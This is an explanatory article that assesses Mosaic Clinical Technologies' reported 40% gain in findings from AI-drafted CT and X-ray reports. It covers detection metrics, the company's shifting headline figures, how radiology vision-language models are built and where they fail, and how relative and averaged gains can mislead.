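# Mosaic's report of 40% more findings on CT and X-ray exams, and how to judge it

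## What Mosaic reported in November 2026

In November 2026 Mosaic Clinical Technologies, an American company that makes software for radiologists, announced the results of a study of 50 conditions across more than 237,000 CT and X-ray exams. For every condition, Mosaic's AI models identified findings beyond those in the radiologists' reports, and experts confirmed the additional findings. The average gain was about 40%. The press release, *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* (2026), described the models' error rates as comparable to or lower than those of the radiologists' reports. It also reported efficiency gains of 27% on CT and 31% on X-ray when radiologists started from a report that a model had drafted.

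A finding is one abnormality or condition recorded for an exam, such as a rib fracture or a collapsed lung. Mosaic compared its models with the original reports, which radiologists had already signed. The models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and produce text, in this case a draft report for a radiologist to correct and sign. Mosaic calls the 40% "enhanced detection", which probably means the number of confirmed findings the model added, as a percentage of those in the original reports.

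The release was out by 11 November. No paper or preprint of the study seems to have followed by early December. A paper would normally give the number of cases of each condition, how the exams were chosen, who the experts were, and what information they had. The comparison with signed reports suggests that the study was retrospective, meaning that radiologists had read and reported the exams before it began.

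The CT efficiency figure is in some doubt. Nina Kottler, Mosaic's chief medical AI officer, discussed the research with the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, and Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, gave her figures as 20% for CT and about 31% for X-ray. The X-ray figure matches the one Mosaic reported in November, but the November figure for CT was 27%. Hall also wrote that both figures came from eight million reports, roughly 34 times the number of exams in the detection study, so the time savings may come from a different and much larger dataset than the 40% increase in findings. The lower CT figure could be a mistake or could reflect a different period or mix of scans. Until Mosaic reconciles the two CT figures, it is fair to quote the gain as 20% to 27%.

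### How a radiologist reads and reports an exam

An ordinary X-ray exam consists of a few flat images. A chest exam often has one from the front and one from the side. In computed tomography (CT), an X-ray tube circles the patient and a computer reconstructs cross-sections of the body, often several hundred per exam. The radiologist scrolls through them more than once, changing the contrast to bring out lung, bone or soft tissue. A CT exam therefore takes longer to read than an X-ray, and the radiologist can miss something in many more places.

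Each exam comes with a request from another clinician that gives the reason for it, such as a cough with fever or a fall from a ladder. The radiologist opens the images, looks up the patient's history and any earlier scans, works through the anatomy, and dictates a report. These steps often happen in separate programs. Imaging Technology News' *Transforming the Radiology Experience Through Integrated AI* (2026) lists separate applications for images, clinical information, launching AI tools, and dictating and finalizing the report, with the radiologist carrying information between them. The report usually has a findings section, which goes through the body region by region, and an "impression", a short conclusion for the clinician who requested the exam. Once the radiologist signs the report, it enters the patient's record.

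Radiologists choose which findings to include in a signed report. A radiologist who notices an old, healed rib fracture may leave it out because it has no bearing on the cough that prompted the exam. A finding's absence from the original report therefore does not prove that the radiologist missed it.

AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners launches new AI-based platform* describes a product called Mosaic Drafting, which writes a first version of an X-ray report for the radiologist to review, edit and sign. The radiologist still has to look at the images, but now also has to check the draft against them. This saves time only if checking and correcting the draft is faster than dictating a report from scratch.

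Mosaic also sells a similarly named product, Mosaic Reporting, which turns a radiologist's own dictation into a structured report. In *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026), released on 18 November, Mosaic Clinical Technologies said that radiologists at the affiliated practices used the product for 75% of their daily reports. This figure measures how widely radiologists use the dictation software. It isn't evidence about drafting, because it doesn't measure how often a model finds something that a radiologist left out.

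### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three measures describe the accuracy of a reader, whether a radiologist or a model. The counts below are invented for illustration and assume 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of them from patients with a collapsed lung.

| | Collapsed lung present | Collapsed lung absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports it | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Reader does not report it | 10 | 931 | 941 |
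| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of exams with the condition in which the reader reports it, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of exams without the condition in which the reader does not report it, here 931 of 950, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of reported findings that are correct, here 40 of 59, or 68%. Despite the 98% specificity, about one in three of this reader's reports of a collapsed lung is wrong, because exams without the condition outnumber exams with it by 19 to 1.

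The effect grows as the condition gets rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the same reader would catch 4 of them and raise about 20 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 17%. In a study of 50 conditions, some are bound to be far more common than others, so a model with the same sensitivity and specificity for all of them would still be right much more often when it reported a common one.

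A study also needs a reference standard, which is the method for deciding which column each exam belongs in. It can be expert review, a later scan or a biopsy. Mosaic used expert review. The choice can change the results a good deal. In a test at the University of Zurich, for example, researchers took 247 chest X-rays and used CT to establish which patients had lung nodules, small round spots that are sometimes early cancers. According to DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* (2026), the most sensitive of six vision-language models detected 27.3% of the nodules, although specificity across the six ranged from moderate to excellent. CT reveals nodules that are too small or too well hidden for anyone to see on an X-ray, so it is a stricter standard than a second look at the same X-ray.

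The Zurich researchers did not train the models for the task or tune their prompts, so the result is weak evidence about models built for radiology, such as Mosaic's. But it shows that a model can have respectable specificity and still miss most findings.

None of Mosaic's headline figures is a sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value. In the interview with Hall, Kottler listed an "enhanced detection rate" alongside those three, as a separate measure that also depends on clinicians checking the cases. It is closest to sensitivity, because a confirmed addition moves an exam from the lower left cell of the table to the upper left. The right-hand column, which contains the false alarms, does not affect the rate, and the only headline information about that column is the statement that error rates were comparable or lower.

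### The companies behind the study

Mosaic belongs to Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the United States, whose network of more than 4,000 radiologists performs over 55 million imaging studies a year. Radiology Partners launched Mosaic as its technology division in July 2025 (Radiology Partners, 2025). The models come from Cognita Imaging, which Stanford scientists founded in 2024, according to Coverager's *Radiology Partners acquires healthcare AI company Cognita Imaging*. Radiology Partners announced Mosaic's purchase of Cognita on 17 November 2025 in *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Acquires Cognita Imaging Inc* (2025). Coverager and Radiology Business' *Radiology Partners acquires healthcare AI company for $80M* both reported a price of $80 million. By the time of the announcement, Cognita had been developing and validating its models with Radiology Partners for more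 than a year. It now operates as Mosaic's AI unit.

The same corporate group builds the models, sells them, and reports how well they perform, so it has an interest in a high detection figure. But the 237,000 exams likely came from the group's own network, though this is not certain. If they did, its affiliated radiologists wrote the original reports, and every confirmed addition is something one of them left out. A practice that sells its reports to hospitals has little reason to inflate the number of omissions. Outsiders cannot tell how far these two incentives offset each other, and they would still need to examine the counts.

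### Three sets of figures in twelve months

The November 2026 study was the third set of results for these models. Mosaic Clinical Technologies released the first with the news of the Cognita purchase. The second came in March 2026, when Mosaic announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to Cognita's chest X-ray model, which was still investigational.

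| | November 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 95,000 X-rays (chest, musculoskeletal, abdominal) and head CTs | Chest X-rays, number not given | More than 237,000 CT and X-ray exams, 50 conditions |
| Method | Preliminary reader studies and retrospective validation, with more than 100 radiologists | Preliminary internal clinical validation | Comparison with original reports, with experts confirming the additions |
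| Detection | Up to 52% higher | "Up to 16% - 65%" higher for certain significant findings | About 40% higher on average, with a gain for every condition |
| Errors | Up to four times fewer significant errors | Not given | Comparable to or lower than in the original reports |
| Time | Read time down by up to 76% | Efficiency up 18% on average | Efficiency up 27% on CT and 31% on X-ray |

Mosaic also reported in its first announcement that 87% to 98% of the AI-generated results needed "one or fewer clinically significant edits", and offered this as a sign of high acceptance among radiologists. But a draft with one clinically significant mistake counts as a success by this measure, so the figure does not show how many drafts were safe to sign without edits.

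The detection figures in the table go from 52% to as much as 65% and then to 40%, but they don't show whether the models improved or got worse, because each is a different kind of summary. An "up to" figure is the best single result in a set. Suppose, for illustration, that a first study of four conditions finds gains of 5%, 10%, 13% and 52%, and a second finds 30%, 38%, 42% and 50%. A company could report the first as "up to 52%" and the second as "40% on average". The headline figure would fall by 12 points even though the average doubled from 20% to 40%. If the first four gains had been 44%, 48%, 48% and 52%, the headlines would be the same, but the average would have fallen from 48% to 40%.

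The best result is often the one most affected by chance, because extreme percentages tend to come from conditions with few cases. If the original reports contain four cases of a condition and a model adds two, the gain is 50%. Adding one more or one fewer would make it 75% or 25%. Testing more conditions makes it more likely that one will show a very high gain by chance, so a company that widens its study can expect its "up to" figure to rise even if the model has not changed.

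The March range is ambiguous because "up to" stands in front of it. It could mean that gains ran from 16% for one finding to 65% for another, or that 16% and 65% are each the best result for some finding, perhaps from the most improved radiologist, and typical gains were smaller. Either way, the range applies only to "certain significant findings", which Mosaic did not name in the announcement.

The time figures have the same defect, more obviously. A 76% cut in read time would let a radiologist read more than four exams in the time one used to take, whereas an 18% average gain in efficiency is modest. Both figures can be right if the 76% came from an unusually favourable type of exam or an unusually quick reader. Neither is a baseline for the 27% and 31% reported in November 2026.

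The exams also differed. The only CT scans in the first study were of the head, and the second study had no CT. The three announcements also differ in whose performance they report. In November 2025, the detection gain was for radiologists and the model working together, while the reduction in errors compared the model's own output with radiologists working alone. In March 2026, the gain was for radiologists using the model. The November 2026 release credits the additional findings to the models themselves. Kottler's description in Hall's interview, of better detection "with adjunctive AI", could refer to the models alone or to radiologists using them. This matters because a radiologist who edits a draft can delete correct additions along with false ones. If a model's drafts contain 40% more confirmed findings, the increase in the reports that radiologists sign may be smaller.

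## How a vision-language model drafts a radiology report

Mosaic does not appear to have published the design of the models behind its figures, but researchers have described several similar ones. These combine an image encoder, which turns images into numbers, with a connector and a language model that writes the text. Chen, Varma and colleagues (2024) presented CheXagent, a Stanford model for chest X-rays, in *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation*. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) described Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model from the company Harrison.ai for mammograms and X-rays of most of the body, in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced Neuro-VL, a University of Michigan model for CT and MRI of the head and neck, in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*.

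### From pixels to words

Suppose a patient with a cough and fever has a chest X-ray. CheXagent uses a 512-by-512-pixel version of the image. Its encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a list of 1,024 numbers, called a token, for each patch. If the patches were 16 by 16 pixels, a typical size, the X-ray would become 1,024 tokens. The encoder then updates each token with information from the others, so the token for a patch at the edge of the lung also reflects its surroundings.

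An X-ray usually has 2,000 or more pixels on a side. Shrinking it makes the computation manageable, but a hairline fracture or the thin edge of a collapsed lung can fade.

The language model's tokens stand for words or pieces of words, and in CheXagent each has 2,560 numbers. The connector is a small neural network that converts the image tokens from 1,024 numbers each to 2,560. The language model then processes the converted tokens together with the words of its instructions.

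At each step, the language model computes a probability for every word that could come next. CheXagent picks the most probable one, adds it to the draft and repeats until the report is complete. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

$$p(\text{report}) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(w_l \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{l-1}, \text{images}, \text{context})$$

Here $w_l$ is the word at position $l$, and $L$ is the length of the report. Each probability depends on both the images and the words already in the draft, and the words can have more influence than the images. In chest reports, "No pleural effusion" very often follows "The lungs are clear", and a language model can learn that pattern from text alone.

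Most report-writing models draft a report in a single pass and cannot check a sentence against the image afterwards, according to *CogRad* (2026). The system in that paper adds a component that re-examines the draft sentence by sentence and rewrites reports with too little support in the image, which takes extra computation. Harrison.ai instead changes how the model picks each word, using its own version of contrastive decoding. In one published form of this method, the software computes each word's probability twice, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, and favours words that the real image makes more likely.

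### Why CT is harder than X-ray

*Merlin* (2024) describes a vision-language model for abdominal CT. According to *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model for Institution-Specific HCC Classification* (2026), the model's training data included more than 6 million slices from 15,331 exams, an average of about 390 per exam.

Neuro-VL's encoder divides a scan into blocks that are 6 slices deep and 16 by 16 pixels across. A CT of 300 slices at 512 by 512 pixels would yield 51,200 blocks, 50 times as many tokens as the X-ray above. The computation grows even faster, because a standard encoder compares every token with every other, and 50 times as many tokens make 2,500 times as many pairs.

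Zhao and colleagues reduced the computation by restricting most of these comparisons. In 16 of the encoder's 24 layers, a token exchanges information only with tokens from adjacent slices. In four others the exchange spans a whole scan, and in the remaining four it spans every scan in the exam. The connector then merges neighbouring tokens in groups of four. This saves memory, but a lesion a few millimetres wide may fill only part of one block, and even less of the merged token. Merlin's developers used a convolutional network, an older type of encoder that processes small neighbourhoods and needs so little memory that they could train the model on a single graphics processor.

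A CT report also gives the model less guidance per image. It covers hundreds of slices and often does not identify the few on which a small bleed may appear. Neuro-VL's developers therefore trained the encoder to match each exam with single sentences as well as with a summary of the whole report, so that a small finding would not get lost among the others.

### Earlier exams and the reason for the exam

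The reason for the exam and any earlier reports are text, so they can go straight into the language model, but earlier images have to pass through the encoder first. The version of Neuro-VL for follow-up exams encodes the current and earlier exams separately and passes both sets of tokens to the language model. After training on about 155,000 such pairs, it correctly answered 87.5% of multiple-choice questions about what had changed, compared with 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

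Giving a model clinical context can correct an error in its draft. Mall and colleagues gave four models a chest X-ray with many cancer deposits in both lungs. From the image alone, Harrison.Rad 1.5+, a version that can also consult other Harrison.ai models, identified the deposits, while GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 all reported pneumonia or COVID-19. When the prompt included the patient's history, Gemini and Claude also gave the right answer, but GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia. Because Harrison.ai chose the case, it is better evidence of the effect of context than of how the models rank.

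Context can also mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues asked models about 320 exams that radiologists had reported as normal. With neutral wording, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a significant abnormality 87.7% of the time. This fell to 64.1% when the question assumed there was an abnormality and to 51.4% when it also named a location. Neuro-VL, whose training had included examples of correcting false assumptions, stayed between 95% and 98% throughout. The reason for an exam is often a suspicion, such as "pneumonia?", so a model without such training may be prone to confirm the requesting clinician's suspicion.

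### Training in stages

Developers usually train the parts separately before they train them together. For CheXagent, Chen and colleagues started with Phi-2, a general language model with 2.7 billion parameters, or adjustable values. They trained it to predict the next word in about 2.7 billion tokens of text, including clinical notes and medical articles.

To train the image encoder, the software takes a batch of images and their reports and adjusts the encoder so that the numbers it produces for each image resemble those of its own report more than those of the other reports. *Foundation Models in Radiology* (Paschali, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that this removes much of the need for experts to label images by hand, because hospital archives already pair images with reports.

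But matching can be too easy, because an encoder can separate a report about a hip replacement from one about pneumonia without learning fine distinctions. Mall and colleagues therefore added "hard negatives", false descriptions that read much like the true one but differ in a clinically decisive detail, and made them harder as training went on. If the true description were "small right pleural effusion", for example, "small left pleural effusion" would be a hard negative.

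To train the model to write, the developers of both CheXagent and Neuro-VL next kept the encoder and language model fixed and adjusted only the connector to make each word of the existing report or its summary more probable.

This means that the model also learns to omit what radiologists habitually leave out. If they rarely mention old rib fractures, the model will rarely mention them either. But it can still learn to report findings that radiologists only occasionally miss. If one radiologist in ten overlooked a certain kind of collapsed lung, for example, the model would still learn to report it from the other nine radiologists' reports. It can therefore find things that are missing from a particular report.

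In the last stage, developers train the model on questions and instructions paired with good answers. CheXagent's 8.5 million examples covered 35 tasks, such as identifying the view or summarizing findings. For Neuro-VL, OpenAI's GPT-5 models generated the questions and answers from radiologists' reports, and people with neuroradiology expertise tested the model after each round of training. They found that its answers changed with the wording of a question, that it described types of scan it hadn't been given, and that it agreed with false assumptions. The team revised the training data each time. Neuro-VL now lists the available scans and describes what is on them before it answers. Zhao and colleagues caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

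| | CheXagent | Harrison.Rad 1.5 | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | Chest X-rays | X-rays of most of the body, mammograms | CT and MRI of the head and neck |
| Language model | Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | Not disclosed | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
| Data for matching images with text | About 1.05 million pairs | About 6 million pairs | About 910,000 exams |
| Data for questions and instructions | 8.5 million examples | About 18 million conversations | 970,000 examples, of which 230,000 compare two exams |

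### What is known about Cognita's models

All three founders of Cognita worked on CheXagent. Zhihong Chen, now its chief technology officer, was joint first author and helped design the study and build the model. Akshay Chaudhari was one of the supervisors, and Louis Blankemeier, now chief executive, contributed to the technical discussions. Cognita lists two other CheXagent authors, Eduardo Reis as its founding radiologist and Curtis Langlotz as an adviser. Blankemeier was lead author on *Merlin*, so the team had built models for both X-ray and CT before the company's products appeared.

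CheXagent is a poor guide to how well Cognita's models perform today. When Mall and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice and other closed questions about chest X-rays, it answered 34.7% correctly, compared with 79.0% for Harrison.Rad 1.5. Cognita has since gained access to far more data through Radiology Partners.

The company's March 2026 announcement on Business Wire describes the chest X-ray model as a proprietary vision-language model that drafts preliminary findings for the whole exam. Cognita says its models interpret each exam "in clinical context", and it trains and validates them on data from Radiology Partners. In Indian Pharma Post's *Mosaic Clinical Technologies’ AI breakthrough earns FDA “Breakthrough Device” designation*, Blankemeier said an input can contain up to 1 billion pixels and listed "reinforcement learning through continuous radiologist feedback" among the requirements.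 The size of the models, the number of training exams and whether the models use earlier images do not seem to be public.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes drafts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. If the score comes from radiologists' edits, the model can learn to avoid mistakes it would otherwise pick up from old reports. It can also learn the radiologists' preferences. If they routinely delete true but minor findings from drafts, the model will learn to leave them out.

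Using one network's data for both training and validation can also make a model look better than it would at an unrelated hospital. The same patients may appear in both sets, and even if they don't, the model may perform better on images and reporting styles like those in its training data. Neuro-VL's developers made sure that no patient had exams in both the training and test sets, and they tested the model on later exams and on public datasets from elsewhere. Mosaic has not said whether it did the same for the 237,000 exams.

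### Older software that flags one condition at a time

Most earlier radiology AI works from a fixed list of conditions. Developers collect images, have experts label each one for a condition such as a brain bleed, and train a classifier to score new exams for that condition. When the score passes a threshold, the software flags the exam or moves it up the radiologist's queue.

Such software is easy to test and adjust because its task is narrow. A hospital can measure its sensitivity and specificity for brain bleeds, and the developer can lower the threshold to catch more of them, although this also produces more false alarms. However, each new condition needs new labels, and the software does not flag conditions outside its list. Harrison.ai also sells such software, and Mall and colleagues acknowledge that it helps with only one part of producing a report. The radiologist still has to combine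 the flags with the patient's history and write the text.

A vision-language model can mention anything it has learned from reports, including rare conditions for which nobody has built a classifier. It can also describe how several findings fit together. But it usually has no separate threshold for each condition, and its omissions are hard to interpret. If a draft doesn't mention a rib fracture, the model may have failed to detect it or may have learned to leave old fractures out. Testing is also harder, because someone has to turn the free text into a list of findings before counting the errors.

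### How drafts go wrong

Content errors were common in CheXagent's drafts. Four trainee radiologists each edited 20 drafts and changed the content of 52.5% of them, but finished faster than when they wrote from scratch. Senior radiologists changed the content of 51.3%. Their reasons included missing findings, false findings and wrong severity. Newer models probably do better, but the types of error are the same.

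An invented finding is a statement with nothing in the image to support it. Mall and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 reported catheters on both sides of a patient's chest when there were none. They also cite a study by Hong and colleagues in which the rate of invented content was 5.7% for the first version of Harrison.Rad, 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 53.8% for a system called MedRAX. Radiologists who check the image can catch an invented finding fairly easily, because they know what to look for. They are more likely to miss one that sounds plausible for the patient, such as mild enlargement of the heart in an older person.

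Omissions are harder to catch because the draft contains nothing to check, so the radiologist has to find the abnormality without help. The draft can also wrongly describe the abnormal area as normal. GPT-5.4 was shown a wrist X-ray with a broken scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, and reported a soft-tissue mass and intact bones. A radiologist who trusted that report might look less carefully at the bones.

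A draft can also name the right abnormality in the wrong place. This error is easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence is correct, and it can be dangerous if a surgeon or other clinician acts on the report. Chen and colleagues gave CheXagent pairs of descriptions that differed in one word, such as "left" or "right", and it chose the correct side 78.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On a different test with more answer options, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 85.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.2%.

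The hardest failure to notice is text based on common report patterns instead of the image. "No pleural effusion" is true of most chest X-rays, so a model that wrote it every time would usually be right. The problem shows only when the image differs from the usual pattern, or when someone alters the image to test whether the text changes.

### Chest X-ray models that do not always need the image

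*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. The researchers gave eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and the eighth was a set of simple classifiers, one for each finding, that received only the image.

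The researchers kept each question the same but swapped the X-ray for another patient's. The correct answer stayed the same in one swap and became the opposite in the other, where a system that relied on the image should have changed its response.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, image needed | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
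|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7% | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifiers (image only) | 72.2%* | 66.0%* | 17.7% | 59.5% |

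*The classifiers could answer only the questions about whether a finding was present.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. When given a new X-ray, Mistral changed about as many answers where the correct answer stayed the same as where it reversed. Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma did use the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

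A text-only model scored 55.3% without seeing the X-rays, which was higher than two of the models that were given them. It scored 91.8% on a subset in which every finding was present, because it tended to answer yes. On questions whose answers depended on the image, the best vision-language model scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only model in balanced accuracy. The classifiers did better than all of the vision-language models on the questions both were tested on, which suggests that the older approach still has an advantage in detecting a single named finding.

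The researchers also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. The three vision-language models that used the image changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. A finding can leave signs elsewhere in the image, so this doesn't prove that the other answers were guesses. But the models were no more confident when their answer depended on the marked area, so their confidence would not help a radiologist identify those answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

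These were yes-or-no questions, and none of the systems was Cognita's. A model drafting a report isn't given a question that names the finding, but it can get similar hints from the patient's age, the reason for the exam and the usual phrasing of reports.

That matters for a count of additional findings. Suppose that 60 of 100 older patients have wear in the spine and the original reports mention it for 30 of them. Without using the images, a model could write "degenerative changes in the spine" for all 100. It would add 30 findings that experts would confirm, doubling the number detected, but it would also be wrong about 40 patients, which the detection figure would not show. Mosaic could test for this by swapping images, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, but it has not reported such a test.

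### Six models and 247 chest X-rays

The lung nodule test mentioned earlier, in which the most sensitive model found 27.3% of nodules, is less informative about Cognita. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* credits the test to Kobe University in Japan, while DQBM credits its own laboratory in Zurich, so it was probably a joint project. The test used 247 X-rays, 154 with a single nodule and 93 with none. The nodules averaged 17.3 mm across, so many were not especially small.

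Five models received a general request for a concise report, with no mention of nodules, and the sixth received no text prompt. Two radiologists then checked whether each draft reported a nodule. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Nodules reported, of 154 | False alarms, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 (27.3%) | 27 (29.0%) |
| RadVLM | 17 (11%) | 0 |
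| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 12 (7.8%) | 11 (11.8%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (6.5%) | 6 (6.5%) |
| MedGemma-4b-it | 8 (5.2%) | 0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 (0.6%) | 4 (4.3%) |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, but its reports of nodules were no better than chance, because it reported them slightly more often in patients without nodules than in patients with them. RadVLM found fewer nodules, but every one it reported was real.

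The six models include small general-purpose models and research models for chest X-rays. None had task-specific training or Cognita's access to Radiology Partners' data, so the 27% figure does not apply to Cognita's models. But training on chest X-rays does not guarantee that a model will detect a particular condition, so a buyer would need Mosaic's results for each of the 50 conditions.

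## Working out what 40% more findings means

### How Radiology Partners' staff define enhanced detection

Mosaic does not appear to have published a definition of "enhanced detection" for the November study. But Kottler helped write one for an earlier document, a joint statement from five radiology societies. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, take the exams in which the AI found a condition that the report did not mention, and divide them by the number of reports that did mention it. They describe the result as the gain available from combining AI and radiologist in the best possible way. This agrees with the working definition used so far:

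$$E = \frac{A}{R}$$

Here $A$ is the number of confirmed findings the model added, and $R$ is the number of findings in the original reports.

The rate also has an absolute version. In *Pertinent Insights on Evaluating the Value of AI Models in Radiology*, Hall (2026) interviewed David Larson of Stanford and Jason Poff, the director of clinical AI at Radiology Partners, about their test of 13 Aidoc models on 88,645 exams. The models' relative rates ran from 4.5% to 60.5%. Their absolute rates, which seem to divide the extra cases by all exams, ran from 0.03% to 2.28%. Mosaic's 40% is almost certainly relative, because an absolute average of 40% would mean that the model newly found each condition in an average of four out of ten exams.

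Some sources use another denominator, the total number of true findings including the added ones. Aidoc summarizes a study of 2,707 head CTs in which its software and the radiologists both found 189 brain bleeds. The software flagged 30 more, of which two neuroradiologists confirmed 10, rejected 12 and called 8 questionable. Dividing 10 by 189 gives a gain of 5.3%. Aidoc instead reports that radiologists initially missed just over 5%, which is 10 divided by 199. The two methods give similar results when the gain is small, but adding 400 findings to 1,000 gives 40% by the first method and 29% by the second. In this study, the choice of denominator matters less than the questionable cases, which would raise the gain from 5.3% to 9.5% if counted as real.

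### What the figure implies about radiologists and the model

Suppose, for illustration, that the original reports contain 1,000 true findings and the model adds 400. The gain is 40%. At least 1,400 findings were there to report, so the radiologists' sensitivity was at most 1,000/1,400, or 71%, and their reports lacked at least 29% of the findings. In general:

$$\text{sensitivity of the original reports} \le \frac{1}{1+E}$$

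It is an upper limit because nobody has counted the findings that both the radiologists and the model missed. If there were another 100 of those, the radiologists' sensitivity would be 67%.

We can infer much less from the gain about the model's own sensitivity, because that sensitivity also depends on how many of the radiologists' 1,000 findings the model detected. Every row below has a gain of 40% and assumes that no finding was missed by both the radiologists and the model.

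| Radiologists' findings that the model also found, of 1,000 | Findings the model added | Model's total | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 400 | 1,350 | 96% |
| 850 | 400 | 1,250 | 89% |
| 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 71% |
| 300 | 400 | 700 | 50% |

In the bottom row, the model misses 700 findings that radiologists reported, so a hospital that let it read alone would get far worse results than it gets from radiologists. The model would still be useful as a second reader, since its 400 additions are real. Mosaic says error rates were comparable or lower. If "errors" include missed findings, which is not clear, the bottom row is unlikely.

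The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many findings both the radiologists and the model missed. In the second row, the model found 85% of the findings that radiologists reported. If it was equally good at finding the ones they did not report, its 400 additions are 85% of about 471, and both missed about 71. Sensitivity would then be 68% for the radiologists and 85% for the model. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations, trapping twice and counting the animals caught both times. The assumption favors the model, though, because findings that radiologists overlook are often faint or small, and a model will probably have trouble detecting many of them too. The true number missed by both is therefore likely to be higher.

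### Averaging across 50 conditions

A single average can describe very different results. Suppose that findings of one condition go from 1,000 to 1,100 and findings of another go from 10 to 17. The gains are 10% and 70%, and their mean is 40%. But the total has gone from 1,010 to 1,117, a pooled gain of only 10.6%. The two averages over $n$ conditions are:

$$E_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{A_i}{R_i} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

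The mean weights every condition equally, however rare it is, while the pooled gain weights each condition by its number of findings in the original reports.

The pooled gain can also be larger than the mean. If the common condition had gained 70% and the rare one 10%, the mean would still be 40%, but the pooled gain would be 69%. So if Mosaic's figure is a mean, it does not show how many more findings the reports would have contained in total.

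Mosaic has not said which average it used. In the November release, Mosaic Clinical Technologies wrote that the models added findings for every condition, "averaging approximately 40% enhanced detection". The company probably calculated 50 separate rates and took their mean, but this is a guess from the wording.

If the 40% figure is a mean, a few conditions could account for most of it. Five conditions with gains of 310% and 45 with gains of 10% would also average 40%. A gain of 310% could come from a condition that radiologists rarely write down, such as mild wear in the spine. The median, the middle value when the 50 gains are put in order, would then be 10%. Mosaic could settle much of the question by publishing the median alongside the mean.

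The report of a gain for every condition is less impressive than it seems, because enhanced detection counts only what the model added, not what it missed, and so cannot be negative. One confirmed addition per condition is enough for a gain in all 50, and in 237,000 exams even a mediocre model would probably manage that for most conditions.

### From a relative gain to extra cases

The practical value of a 40% gain depends on how common the condition is. If radiologists record 20 cases per 1,000 exams, a 40% gain adds 8 more, or one extra case in every 125 exams. If they record one case per 1,000, it adds one in every 2,500.

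Breast screening data show how much the two measures can differ. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the number of cancers found per 1,000 exams, with and without AI, in eight studies. Four of the studies are below, including MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial.

| Study | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI | Relative gain | Extra cancers per 1,000 |
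|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD (2023) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4% | 0.2 |
| MASAI (2025) | 5.0 | 6.4 | 29% | 1.4 |
| Elias-Cabot (2024) | 5.8 | 9.0 | 54% | 3.2 |
| Nepute (2025) | 3.7 | 6.1 | 65% | 2.4 |

The Nepute study had the largest relative gain of the four, but the Elias-Cabot study had more extra cancers per 1,000 exams, because it started from a higher rate. These studies measured what radiologists found in screening when they had AI, which is a harder test than comparing a model's output with old reports.

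A small absolute gain can still be valuable. RT Medical, in a post on its blog about a published study, reports that an Aidoc model helped radiologists find 26 additional pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs) in 29,500 CT exams over 18 months, or about one per 1,100 exams. A missed clot can kill, so a hospital might reasonably value those 26 cases more than several hundred extra mentions of old fractures.

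### What radiologists record when they use the model

"40% more findings" could mean three different things. In the example where the model also found 850 of the radiologists' 1,000 findings, the model alone finds 1,250, or 25% more than the radiologists did. The model and the radiologists together could find 1,400, or 40% more. If radiologists using the model accept 70% of the 400 added findings, they record 1,280, or 28% more.

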